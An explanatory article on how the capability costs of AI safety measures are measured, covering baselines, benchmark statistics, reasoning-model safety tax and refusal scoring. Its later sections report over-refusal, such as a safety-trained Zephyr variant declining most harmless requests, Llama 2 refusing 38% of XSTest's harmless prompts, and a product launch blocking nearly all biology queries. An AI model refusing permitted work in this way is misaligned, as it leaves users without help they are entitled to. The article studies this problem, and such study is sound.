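# How the capability costs of AI safety measures are measured, and what the measurements miss

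## What a capability cost is and what it is measured against

The capability cost of an AI safety measure is the performance a system loses on legitimate tasks because of the measure. A safety measure is any change a developer makes to a model, or to the software around it, to reduce harm. Most of the research concerns large language models, which first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents (pretraining) and are then trained further to become assistants. If a safety measure makes a model write worse code than a rival's, customers who need code will switch to the rival, which gives the developer a reason to weaken the measure.

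To get a number, researchers pick a task, score two models on it and subtract:

capability cost on task T = baseline model's score on T − treated model's score on T

The treated model has the safety measure. The baseline model is the comparison, ideally identical except that it lacks the measure. A positive capability cost is a loss and a negative one is a gain. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pretrained model solves 60 of 100 programming problems. Assistant training raises that to 70, because the model now does what the prompt asks. Further training to refuse dangerous requests lowers it to 68. The developer then adds a classifier that screens requests, and it wrongly blocks three problems the model would have solved, so the finished product solves 65.

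The product's capability cost is −5 (a gain) when measured against the raw pretrained model, 5 against the assistant without its safety steps, and 3 against the product's own model with the classifier switched off. A developer could correctly quote any of these figures, but only the 5 measures the cost of the safety work as a whole.

### Kinds of safety measure and their baselines

Safety training continues a model's training so that it declines harmful requests or handles them carefully. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, selected knowledge. Safety training and unlearning both change the model's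 weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned, and the natural baseline is the copy saved just before the change.

Data filtering acts earlier, by removing documents from the pretraining data. In 2021, Ngo and colleagues filtered out documents that a language model associated with a set of trigger phrases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the resulting models produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language. Filtering leaves no unfiltered model to compare against, so an exact baseline requires a second pretraining run on the unfiltered data, which takes a lot of computing. According to the same paper, pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for the reinforcement learning later applied to a model of the same size.

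Steering adds to or subtracts from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running, to push its output away from unwanted behaviour. This changes the model's computation but not its weights. A classifier is a separate check that inspects requests or answers and blocks the ones it flags, without changing the model's weights or computation. A developer can switch either measure off and run the test a second time to get an exact baseline.

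A system can have a capability cost even when its model is intact. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested an early screen for harmful prompts at the AI company Anthropic. It measured how far a prompt's activations were from those of ordinary helpful requests. Given a random pair of prompts, one harmful and one ordinary, the best version rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, or about 94% with ten harmful examples to work from. The two groups overlap, so a threshold strict enough to stop most harmful prompts will also stop some ordinary ones.

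### Three alignment taxes

Lost performance is one part of the alignment tax, the established name for all the costs of making an AI system safe. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the term goes back to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Leike, one of the two team leads behind OpenAI's early assistant model InstructGPT, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

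Leike defines the performance tax separately for each capability, as the drop in performance relative to an unaligned baseline. A model can therefore have a performance tax on translation but none on programming. He would also measure the tax as the extra computing the more aligned model needs to match the baseline's performance. The development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time Leike wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model in three. From here on, capability cost means only the performance tax.

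### The first measurements, 2021 and 2022

One of the earliest tests involved almost no training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. They scored the same models with and without the prompt, which gave an unusually clean baseline. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights) did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size. The formatting of the Lambada questions affected the score much more than the prompt did, so such a small loss is hard to interpret. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce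 capabilities.

InstructGPT followed in March 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained GPT-3 on the examples, then used the rankings for reinforcement learning. Contractors greatly preferred the resulting assistant, but its scores fell on several public tests. The table gives results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained a few worked examples ("few-shot" testing). Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

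| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised assistant | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

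The last column shows the results of OpenAI's fix, which was to keep training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, with eight such examples for every practice answer. This removed the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 and turned the one on HellaSwag into a gain, but some of the loss on DROP and translation remained. The fix looks much weaker with no worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), where it restored only about two of the 14 points that reinforcement learning had taken off DROP. On their smallest model, the team also tried the obvious alternative, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it failed even at a hundred times its usual strength. OpenAI's fix lowered the performance tax but raised the development tax, because it doubled the time the reinforcement learning took.

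The HellaSwag row shows how the measured loss depends on the baseline. Reinforcement learning without the pretraining mix scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the supervised assistant. Even the second comparison is inexact, because the reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which had trained for fewer passes over the examples and with some pretraining data mixed in. The table also mostly records the capability lost in making an assistant, rather than in making it safe, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training and let the model comply with harmful requests.

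A month later Anthropic published results for training that did aim at harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, ran RLHF on both, and averaged the scores of models with up to 52 billion parameters on seven standard tests. The small models lost performance, sometimes severely. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their raw versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot. The people giving feedback had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, which Bai and colleagues note may have favoured the larger models.

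In OpenAI's results, the largest of the three models had the largest few-shot loss from reinforcement learning without the mix on all four tests in the table, so the capability cost does not always disappear with size. Different choices of tests explain some of the disagreement with Anthropic's results, but both laboratories used HellaSwag, and Anthropic's large models improved on it while OpenAI's got worse. This may be because OpenAI first trained on written demonstrations, a step that Anthropic skipped, but neither laboratory ran the experiment that would settle the question.

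### How a cost can be negative

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not attempt the task it is given. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, which is a reasonable way to continue the text. InstructGPT wrote the story. Safety training that makes a model attempt the task will raise its score on many tests, whether or not the model has learned anything new.

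If so, better prompting of the baseline should shrink the gain, and it does. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to get it to follow instructions. In Anthropic's programming test, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter code model's score, but a good prompt without RLHF improved it slightly more.

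The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its main example of a technique that makes models both safer and more capable, and notes that every major laboratory adopted it. A commenter replied that the right comparison is with a model rewarded only for helpfulness, and doubted that such a model would be any less capable. The commenter seems right about the baseline. The gain over a raw model comes from RLHF as a whole, and the harmlessness training may slightly reduce that gain.

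Some indirect evidence supports that reading. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold in training the model that scores answers, its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest. Unlike the comparison with a raw model, this experiment changes only the safety component. But it tested the scoring model, and the change in the assistant's own work could be larger or smaller.

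### Intended and unintended loss

The capability cost of a safety measure is the unintended loss of ability it causes. If a developer wants a model to stop explaining how to make a nerve agent, a decline in that ability is intended and means the measure worked. A decline in any other ability is unintended and counts as capability cost.

A single test score can mix the intended loss of hazardous knowledge with the unintended loss of other knowledge. On an exam of 1,000 questions, 50 of which test hazardous knowledge, a model might answer 80% of each kind correctly. If it fails all 50 after treatment and does as well as before on the rest, its score drops from 80% to 76%, but its capability cost is zero. A different model's score could drop by the same four points if it kept all its hazardous knowledge and lost some of its knowledge of chemistry.

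InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation were clearly unintended. So was the loss Leike describes in DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious launch safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Refusals are more contested. The commenter on the negative-tax essay counted a model's refusal to do "unaligned stuff" as a loss of capability, which the authors thought was a stretch. A refusal counts as a capability cost only when the request is harmless, because the loss is intended when the request is harmful. How to score refusals of harmless requests is a separate problem.

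The line is not always easy to draw, because the same ability can have both harmful and beneficial uses. Ouyang and colleagues observe that a model that writes abusive text would do harm as a public chatbot but could help someone build training data for an abuse detector. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that training a model to avoid toxic language can make it worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because such text is correlated with toxic language in the training data. In the first case, whether losing the ability counts as a loss depends on who is using the model, and a developer has to decide that before any test can measure it. In the second case, the loss is unintended under any definition, and a test that contains no text from these groups will miss it.

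## Benchmark scores before and after: MMLU, MT-Bench and what an average can hide

Most claims that a safety measure leaves a model's abilities intact are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Two that appear often in this research are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of short conversations that another model grades.

### How the two tests work

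Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built MMLU because models had overtaken people on earlier language tests within about a year (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Students collected 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test uses 14,079 of them, with at least 100 in every subject, and the remaining questions are used as worked examples or to adjust settings.

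An MMLU prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions, adds the new question and ends with "Answer:". The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token, so the model never writes out an answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Guessing gives 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would reach about 89.8%. The method is fast and needs no grader, but it measures only the choice of letter, so a model that had started refusing harmless questions could score the same as before.

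*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test of conversation. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, marks each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean of all 160 marks.

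GPT-4 was a fairly good judge. When neither called a tie, GPT-4 and a human expert agreed on the better of two answers 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. But agreement was only about 70% when the models being compared were closely matched, and rose to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A baseline model and its treated copy are usually closely matched, so GPT-4 is least reliable when it is used to measure a capability cost. It also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, although giving it a reference solution cut that to 3.

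### Which tests the papers use

Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of test because each measures abilities that the other misses. LLaMA-13B, a raw pretrained model, scored 47.0% on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. Alpaca-13B, the same model after training to follow instructions, scored 48.1% and 4.53. The training hardly changed the model's knowledge but made it much better at conversation. A safety measure could do the reverse, so a researcher who runs both tests can check for lost knowledge and for worse conversation. Both tests are also public, automatic and inexpensive to run.

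Recent papers follow that advice unevenly. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the safety of fine-tuned models, includes both tests but uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute marks are likely to shift when the judge changes, so these marks are not comparable with GPT-4's. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) runs both tests on models after unlearning, and adds ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Three of its four unlearning methods also used TruthfulQA in training, as the material to preserve, which makes it a poor check for losses under those methods. The TruthfulQA score rose under all three.

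Other papers use MMLU without MT-Bench. *SoSBench* (2025) reports that unlearning hazardous science made two models safer but lowered their accuracy on science-heavy tests such as MMLU. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained a model on invented records of AI agents at work, some of them behaving harmfully. Dixit was studying how bad behaviour spreads rather than testing a safety measure, but also checked for lost capability, and concluded from MMLU alone that the training had not degraded the model's capabilities.

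Papers on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, tend to use other tests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses competition mathematics and graduate-level science. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a new method of safety training, also measures the loss in reasoning performance.

### What size of loss the tests can detect

RMU, one of the unlearning methods in Ko and colleagues' study, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous biology texts while keeping them steady on ordinary text. It lowered the MMLU score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 58.5% to 57.4% and its MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.96. Ko and colleagues call these decreases marginal. Whether either decrease is more than chance depends on how one compares the scores.

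A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on that whole supply. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

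where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For Zephyr's 58.5% on 14,079 questions, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points. The treated model's is about the same. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.42² + 0.42²), or 0.59 points. The fall of 1.1 points is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require before they call a difference statistically significant.

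But the runs are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both, and an easy one easy for both. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, which removes this shared difficulty. Each question then counts as −1 (the treated model lost it), +1 (gained it) or 0 (no change). If a share c of the questions changed between right and wrong, and the score fell by d, then

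standard error of the difference = √((c − d²) / n)

The total scores do not reveal c, the share of questions that only one of the two models got right. If c was 6%, the treated model would have lost about 500 questions that the baseline model got right and gained about 345 that the baseline got wrong, a net loss of 155. The standard error would then shrink to 0.21 points, so the same 1.1-point fall would be more than five standard errors.

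The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 6%. If 15% of the questions had changed, the fall would still be more than three standard errors. Treating the runs as independent amounts to assuming that 49% changed, and that the treated copy was no more likely to get a question right if Zephyr had. So RMU very probably lowered Zephyr's MMLU score, and a paired comparison of the stored answers could confirm it without running either model again.

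MT-Bench has far fewer questions, only 80. If the difference between the two models' marks, averaged over the two turns of each question, has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 2 / √80, or 0.22. The fall of 0.30 is 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Treating the 160 marks as independent would understate the standard error, because a model that goes wrong in the first turn often has to build on its error in the second.

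Some independent evidence suggests that MT-Bench is this noisy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 13B to save memory, which should not improve the model. Under one compression method, its MT-Bench score still rose from 6.52 to 6.86. They attributed gains of this kind to noise in GPT-4's grading. This 0.34-point gain was slightly larger than the loss Ko and colleagues measured after RMU.

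The table also shows the smallest true drop in score that each comparison would detect four times out of five. Miller calls this the minimum detectable effect, and it is about 2.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Measured fall | Standard error | Smallest fall it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, runs treated as independent | 1.1 points | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| MMLU, question by question (assuming 6% changed) | 1.1 points | 0.21 | 0.6 |
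| MT-Bench, question by question (assuming a standard deviation of 2) | 0.30 marks | 0.22 | 0.63 |

MT-Bench would need about 350 questions to detect a fall of 0.30 marks four times out of five. As it stands, it can still show larger losses, including some that MMLU misses. Ko and colleagues also tested another unlearning method, NPOGD, on a different model. The model's MMLU score was practically unchanged (53.5% before, 53.6% after), but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.04, about three standard errors under the same assumption.

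Standard errors can also be too small when questions come in groups. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT's score fell, has many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several wrong. Using real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. If OpenAI's scores were equally uncertain, the two points that InstructGPT still lost on DROP after OpenAI's fix would be only about one standard error of the difference.

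None of these calculations covers the randomness of the safety measure itself. Repeating the same unlearning with another random seed would produce a slightly different model with a slightly different score. To estimate that variation, a researcher has to apply the safety measure several times and test each resulting model.

### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

A significance test rejects the assumption that nothing changed only if the evidence against it is strong. If the two MMLU runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Zephyr's change in score runs from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 2.25 points. A paper could therefore truthfully report "no significant drop", even though a two-point loss fits the data as well as no loss does.

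A drop in score is less likely to be statistically significant on a smaller test. Dixit gives a sample size of 100 for all but one set of evaluations. If that means 100 MMLU questions, and 6% of answers changed between right and wrong, a question-by-question comparison would usually detect only falls of about 7 points or more. If Dixit instead compared the totals as independent runs, the smallest fall usually detected would be about 16 points at an accuracy of around 80%. Dixit's comparison would probably have missed a loss as large as the largest in Ko and colleagues' MMLU results.

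An equivalence test avoids this problem by starting from the opposite assumption, that the loss is too large, and requiring evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable. After running the benchmark, the researcher works out how large the true loss could plausibly be, and claims that the capability survived only if even that figure is below the margin. For the usual 5% error rate, the plausible upper limit is the measured fall plus 1.645 standard errors. (Strictly, this is a non-inferiority test. A full equivalence test would also rule out a large gain, which matters less here.)

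For RMU on MMLU, the upper limit is 1.4 points with the paired comparison and 2.1 with the independent one. With a margin of 2 points, the paired comparison would support the claim that the loss is acceptable and the independent one would not, although both use the same two scores. With a margin of 1 point, neither would support it.

On MT-Bench, the upper limit on the fall in score is 0.67 marks, so the model would fail a test that allows a loss of up to half a mark. With a margin of 0.3 marks, it would fail even if the measured fall were zero, because 1.645 standard errors is 0.37 marks. MT-Bench would need about 275 questions for a model with no true loss to pass at that margin four times out of five.

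The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they might see an upper limit of 1.4 and decide that 1.5 was acceptable all along. The margin depends on what the model is for, so the researcher can't derive it from statistics. A one-point loss on MMLU may not matter to someone who wants help with letters, but it could matter a lot to someone if the whole loss falls on the subject they work in.

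### How an average dilutes a loss

MMLU's total gives every question equal weight, so a loss in one subject affects it only in proportion to that subject's size:

change in total = (questions in the subject / questions in the test) × change in the subject

Suppose that a safety measure wipes out one subject, so that the model drops from 50% to the 25% it would get by guessing, and leaves everything else alone. The effect on the total depends on how many questions the subject has:

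| Questions in the subject | Fall in the subject | Fall in the MMLU total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the minimum) | 25 points | 0.18 points |
| 166 (an assumed size) | 25 points | 0.29 points |
| 247 (the average) | 25 points | 0.44 points |

Even in the last row, the total falls by less than the 0.6 points that the paired comparison, the more sensitive of the two MMLU comparisons, would usually detect. A model's accuracy on an average-sized subject could therefore drop to the level of guessing without being detected.

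When the total does fall, it doesn't show how the losses are distributed across subjects. Zephyr's net loss of 155 questions could amount to two or three per subject. It would also be enough to reduce scores in six subjects of 100 questions each from 50% to the level of random guessing. These outcomes would be very different for a user.

The obvious remedy is to publish the scores by subject. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended MMLU for this purpose, as a way to find a model's blind spots. A collapse in one subject would be easy to see, since a fall from 50% to 25% on 100 questions is almost four standard errors, even if the two runs are treated as independent. Across 57 subjects, about three would show a significant change at the 5% level by chance alone, so a careful researcher would set a stricter threshold, but a fall of this size would still pass it.

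Smaller losses are still hard to detect. A fall from 50% to 40% in the same subject is only 1.4 standard errors when the two scores are treated as independent. And no breakdown can show a loss in a subject that MMLU leaves out.

### Equal scores, different answers

Two models can get the same benchmark score and still disagree on many questions. Dutta and colleagues compared compressed models, most of which store their numbers less precisely to save memory, with the originals. They counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped.

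The gains almost cancel the losses, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model answered correctly and 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. Compression changes all the probabilities a little, and a small change is more likely to alter the model's answer when the gap is narrow.

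In one compressed version of that model, 5.0% of the originally correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. On a hypothetical 100-question exam where the original model got 60 right, 3 correct answers and about 5 incorrect ones would change. If 2 of the 5 incorrect answers became correct, the score would fall by one point, although about eight answers had changed.

These results make the 6% in the MMLU calculation plausible, since Llama 2 70B had flip rates of 3–8% under compression of that strength. But unlearning is a different kind of change, so its flip rate could be higher or lower. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates the flip rate to how far the two models' probabilities differ, but again for compressed models. No one appears to have published a comparable count for safety training, although any laboratory that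 keeps its MMLU answers could make one.

A high flip rate does not prove that a model has become worse. Most flips happen where the model was nearly undecided, so they are better evidence of how much the model has changed than of how much knowledge it has lost. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, but they did find other signs of damage. All six compressed versions of Llama 2 70B scored between 6.80 and 7.23 on MT-Bench, below the original's 7.43. When they read the answers of two of these versions, they found problems on about 30 of the 80 questions, such as false physics about a satellite's orbit, though they acknowledge that this reading was subjective.

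Compression is meant to produce a copy of the original model, so any difference counts against it. Because a safety measure is supposed to change some answers, a flip count for one would have to leave out questions on the hazardous topic.

### A loss that benchmarks did show

Benchmarks can reveal a capability loss when it is large and the test uses the damaged ability. Huang and colleagues studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct. The reasoning training had made them less safe. The main one, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 16.7% for Qwen-32B-instruct.

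They then trained each model to be safe again, using five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, their own dataset, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier study, contains long chains of reasoning that lead to safe answers. To measure any loss of capability, they used AIME24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition), GPQA (science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, in percent.

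| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight processors, almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model scored lower on all three tests than the assistant had before any reasoning training. The fall on MATH500 alone is more than 16 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. The short, fixed reasoning in the training examples may have taught the model to stop thinking early on every question, including mathematics.

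The capability loss from SafeChain is less certain. The average fell by 7.1 points, but it gives AIME24's 30 problems as much weight as MATH500's 500, and the drop on AIME24 amounts to three problems. On GPQA the model lost a net 14 questions out of 198, or 7.1 points. Miller calculates that, under certain assumptions about how difficulty varies, a test of that size would usually detect only differences of 13.2 points or more. Sampling ten answers to each question instead of one would lower that to 7.5 points, still slightly more than the GPQA loss. The fall on MATH500 is about two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. All three scores fell, so the loss is probably real, but its size could be quite different from 7 points.

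On the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured capability loss with GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by two questions, or 1 point, while harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered the score of the third model, LIMO, by 8 points without making it safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own reasoning.

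SafeChain reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues present their results as contradicting this. The tests are small and the results have no error bars, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

Huang and colleagues say their procedure simplifies how companies train reasoning models. Their safety examples were all harmful questions, with no ordinary tasks mixed in to maintain the model's other skills. OpenAI had found with InstructGPT that mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the lost performance. The DirectRefusal result is therefore better evidence of how much damage careless safety training can do than of how much capability a commercial model loses to safety training.

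The choice of test also matters. DirectRefusal seems to have damaged the model's written reasoning. An MMLU run scored by the probability of a single answer letter would have skipped that reasoning and might have shown a much smaller loss.

Later work has tried to reduce the capability loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including better safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. This is surprising given how badly DirectRefusal did, and it suggests that length alone does not explain the damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods it covered reduced the loss, but that a slight loss remained.

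*SAVeR²* aims to improve safety without reducing general capability. It trains the model on moderately difficult safety examples and rewards it using criteria that a program can check. It counts a method as having no safety tax if the treated model reasons at least as well as the original. This definition is sensible for true performance, but measured scores contain noise. A model that lost no reasoning ability would score below the original about half the time, and one that lost a little would sometimes score above it. The comparison therefore needs an error bar and a margin, especially as new methods reduce the losses.

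### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues recorded GPT-4 scores of 86.4% on MMLU and 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The MMLU score is close to the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts, and the leading models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4.

A strong model finds most of the questions easy, so it can become noticeably worse and still choose the right letter, because it originally gave that letter a much higher probability than the others. The score can therefore miss the decline, even though a high score has plenty of room to fall and random error shrinks near the maximum, where p × (1 − p) gets smaller as p approaches 1. The results of Dutta and colleagues fit this explanation. The same compression method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier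 test of everyday physical sense. MT-Bench also can't show a difference between two answers that both deserve full marks, because the judge cannot give more than 10.

Saturation is less of a problem in most of the experiments described here, which used small or middling models. Zephyr scored 58.5% on MMLU, so many questions were near the edge of its ability, where damage would lower its score. A similar score change in a leading model would not necessarily mean a similarly small loss.

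Harder tests are the natural replacement, but many of them are short. On AIME24, each problem is worth 3.3 points. Miller calculates that a typical paired comparison needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1-point difference would take about 8,700. Few people can write thousands of problems that are hard for the best models.

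## Refusals and fallbacks: how scoring rules change the measured cost

Even a benchmark with many hard questions can miss a capability cost if its scoring ignores refusals. When a system declines a harmless request or hands it to a weaker model, the tester must choose whether to record a wrong answer, leave the question out, or score the weaker model's reply. On one science test, that choice changed a leading model's score by almost 38 points.

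### How a model can refuse and keep its MMLU score

MMLU scoring considers only the four answer letters, so it cannot detect a refusal. Suppose safety training has made a model apologise in reply to almost everything. If the correct answer to a question is C, the model might give "Sorry" a 96% chance of being the next word, C 2%, and the other three letters 0.5% each. The scoring program would pick C and mark the answer correct, although a user would have received an apology.

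The format of the prompt can hide refusals too. Chat software wraps each user message in a chat template, markers that show the model where the user's turn begins and ends. Models learn to refuse in this format, but standard MMLU runs leave the template out. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier researchers tested safety with the template and usefulness without it. No real product works that way, because the software cannot switch the template on or off depending on what the user is about to ask.

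Their main example was Zephyr + R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained to refuse harmful requests even after an attacker had altered them. It scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, though Zephyr is not an exact baseline because the two models were trained differently. Xhonneux and colleagues gave both models 40 harmless requests with the template on, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". Zephyr answered all 40, while the R2D2 model answered only 17.

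Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions asked with the chat template on, while the R2D2 model refused 308. If the R2D2 model would have answered 61.7% of those 308 correctly, in line with its overall accuracy, counting the refusals as wrong answers would lower its score by 3.3 points. The standard MMLU score does not include this loss.

The harmful examples used to train the R2D2 model were mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands in general. It would not respond to "Tell me a story" but did respond to "Could you please tell me a story?" MMLU questions are not phrased as commands, which may be why the model refused only 5% of them, compared with more than half of the 40 requests.

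MT-Bench, the conversation test, does use the template. R2D2 scored 5.74 on it, compared with Zephyr's 7.28. But a version of Zephyr that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with their own method scored about the same, 5.51, while refusing almost none of the 40 requests. A low MT-Bench score can come from refusals or poor answers, and the total does not distinguish them.

### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers have built separate tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. The best known is *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also includes 200 harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui and colleagues,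 used language models to generate about 80,000 similar harmless prompts in ten categories. Among the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

A low over-refusal rate applies only to the topics tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports very low over-refusal rates on prompts about the company's usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. Yet Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The two are compatible because the rates measure how the model responds to selected prompts, while separate classifiers, which can keep a prompt from reaching the model, did the blocking.

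### One model sold as two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers (distillation), and frontier AI development. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mostly organisations that defend important software, with the relevant classifiers off.

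What happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and phone apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app shows which model answered. The API, the interface that other companies' software uses, blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can resend the request to another model or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back to another model and record the switch as an event in the session. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, the coding tool Claude Code put this record in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

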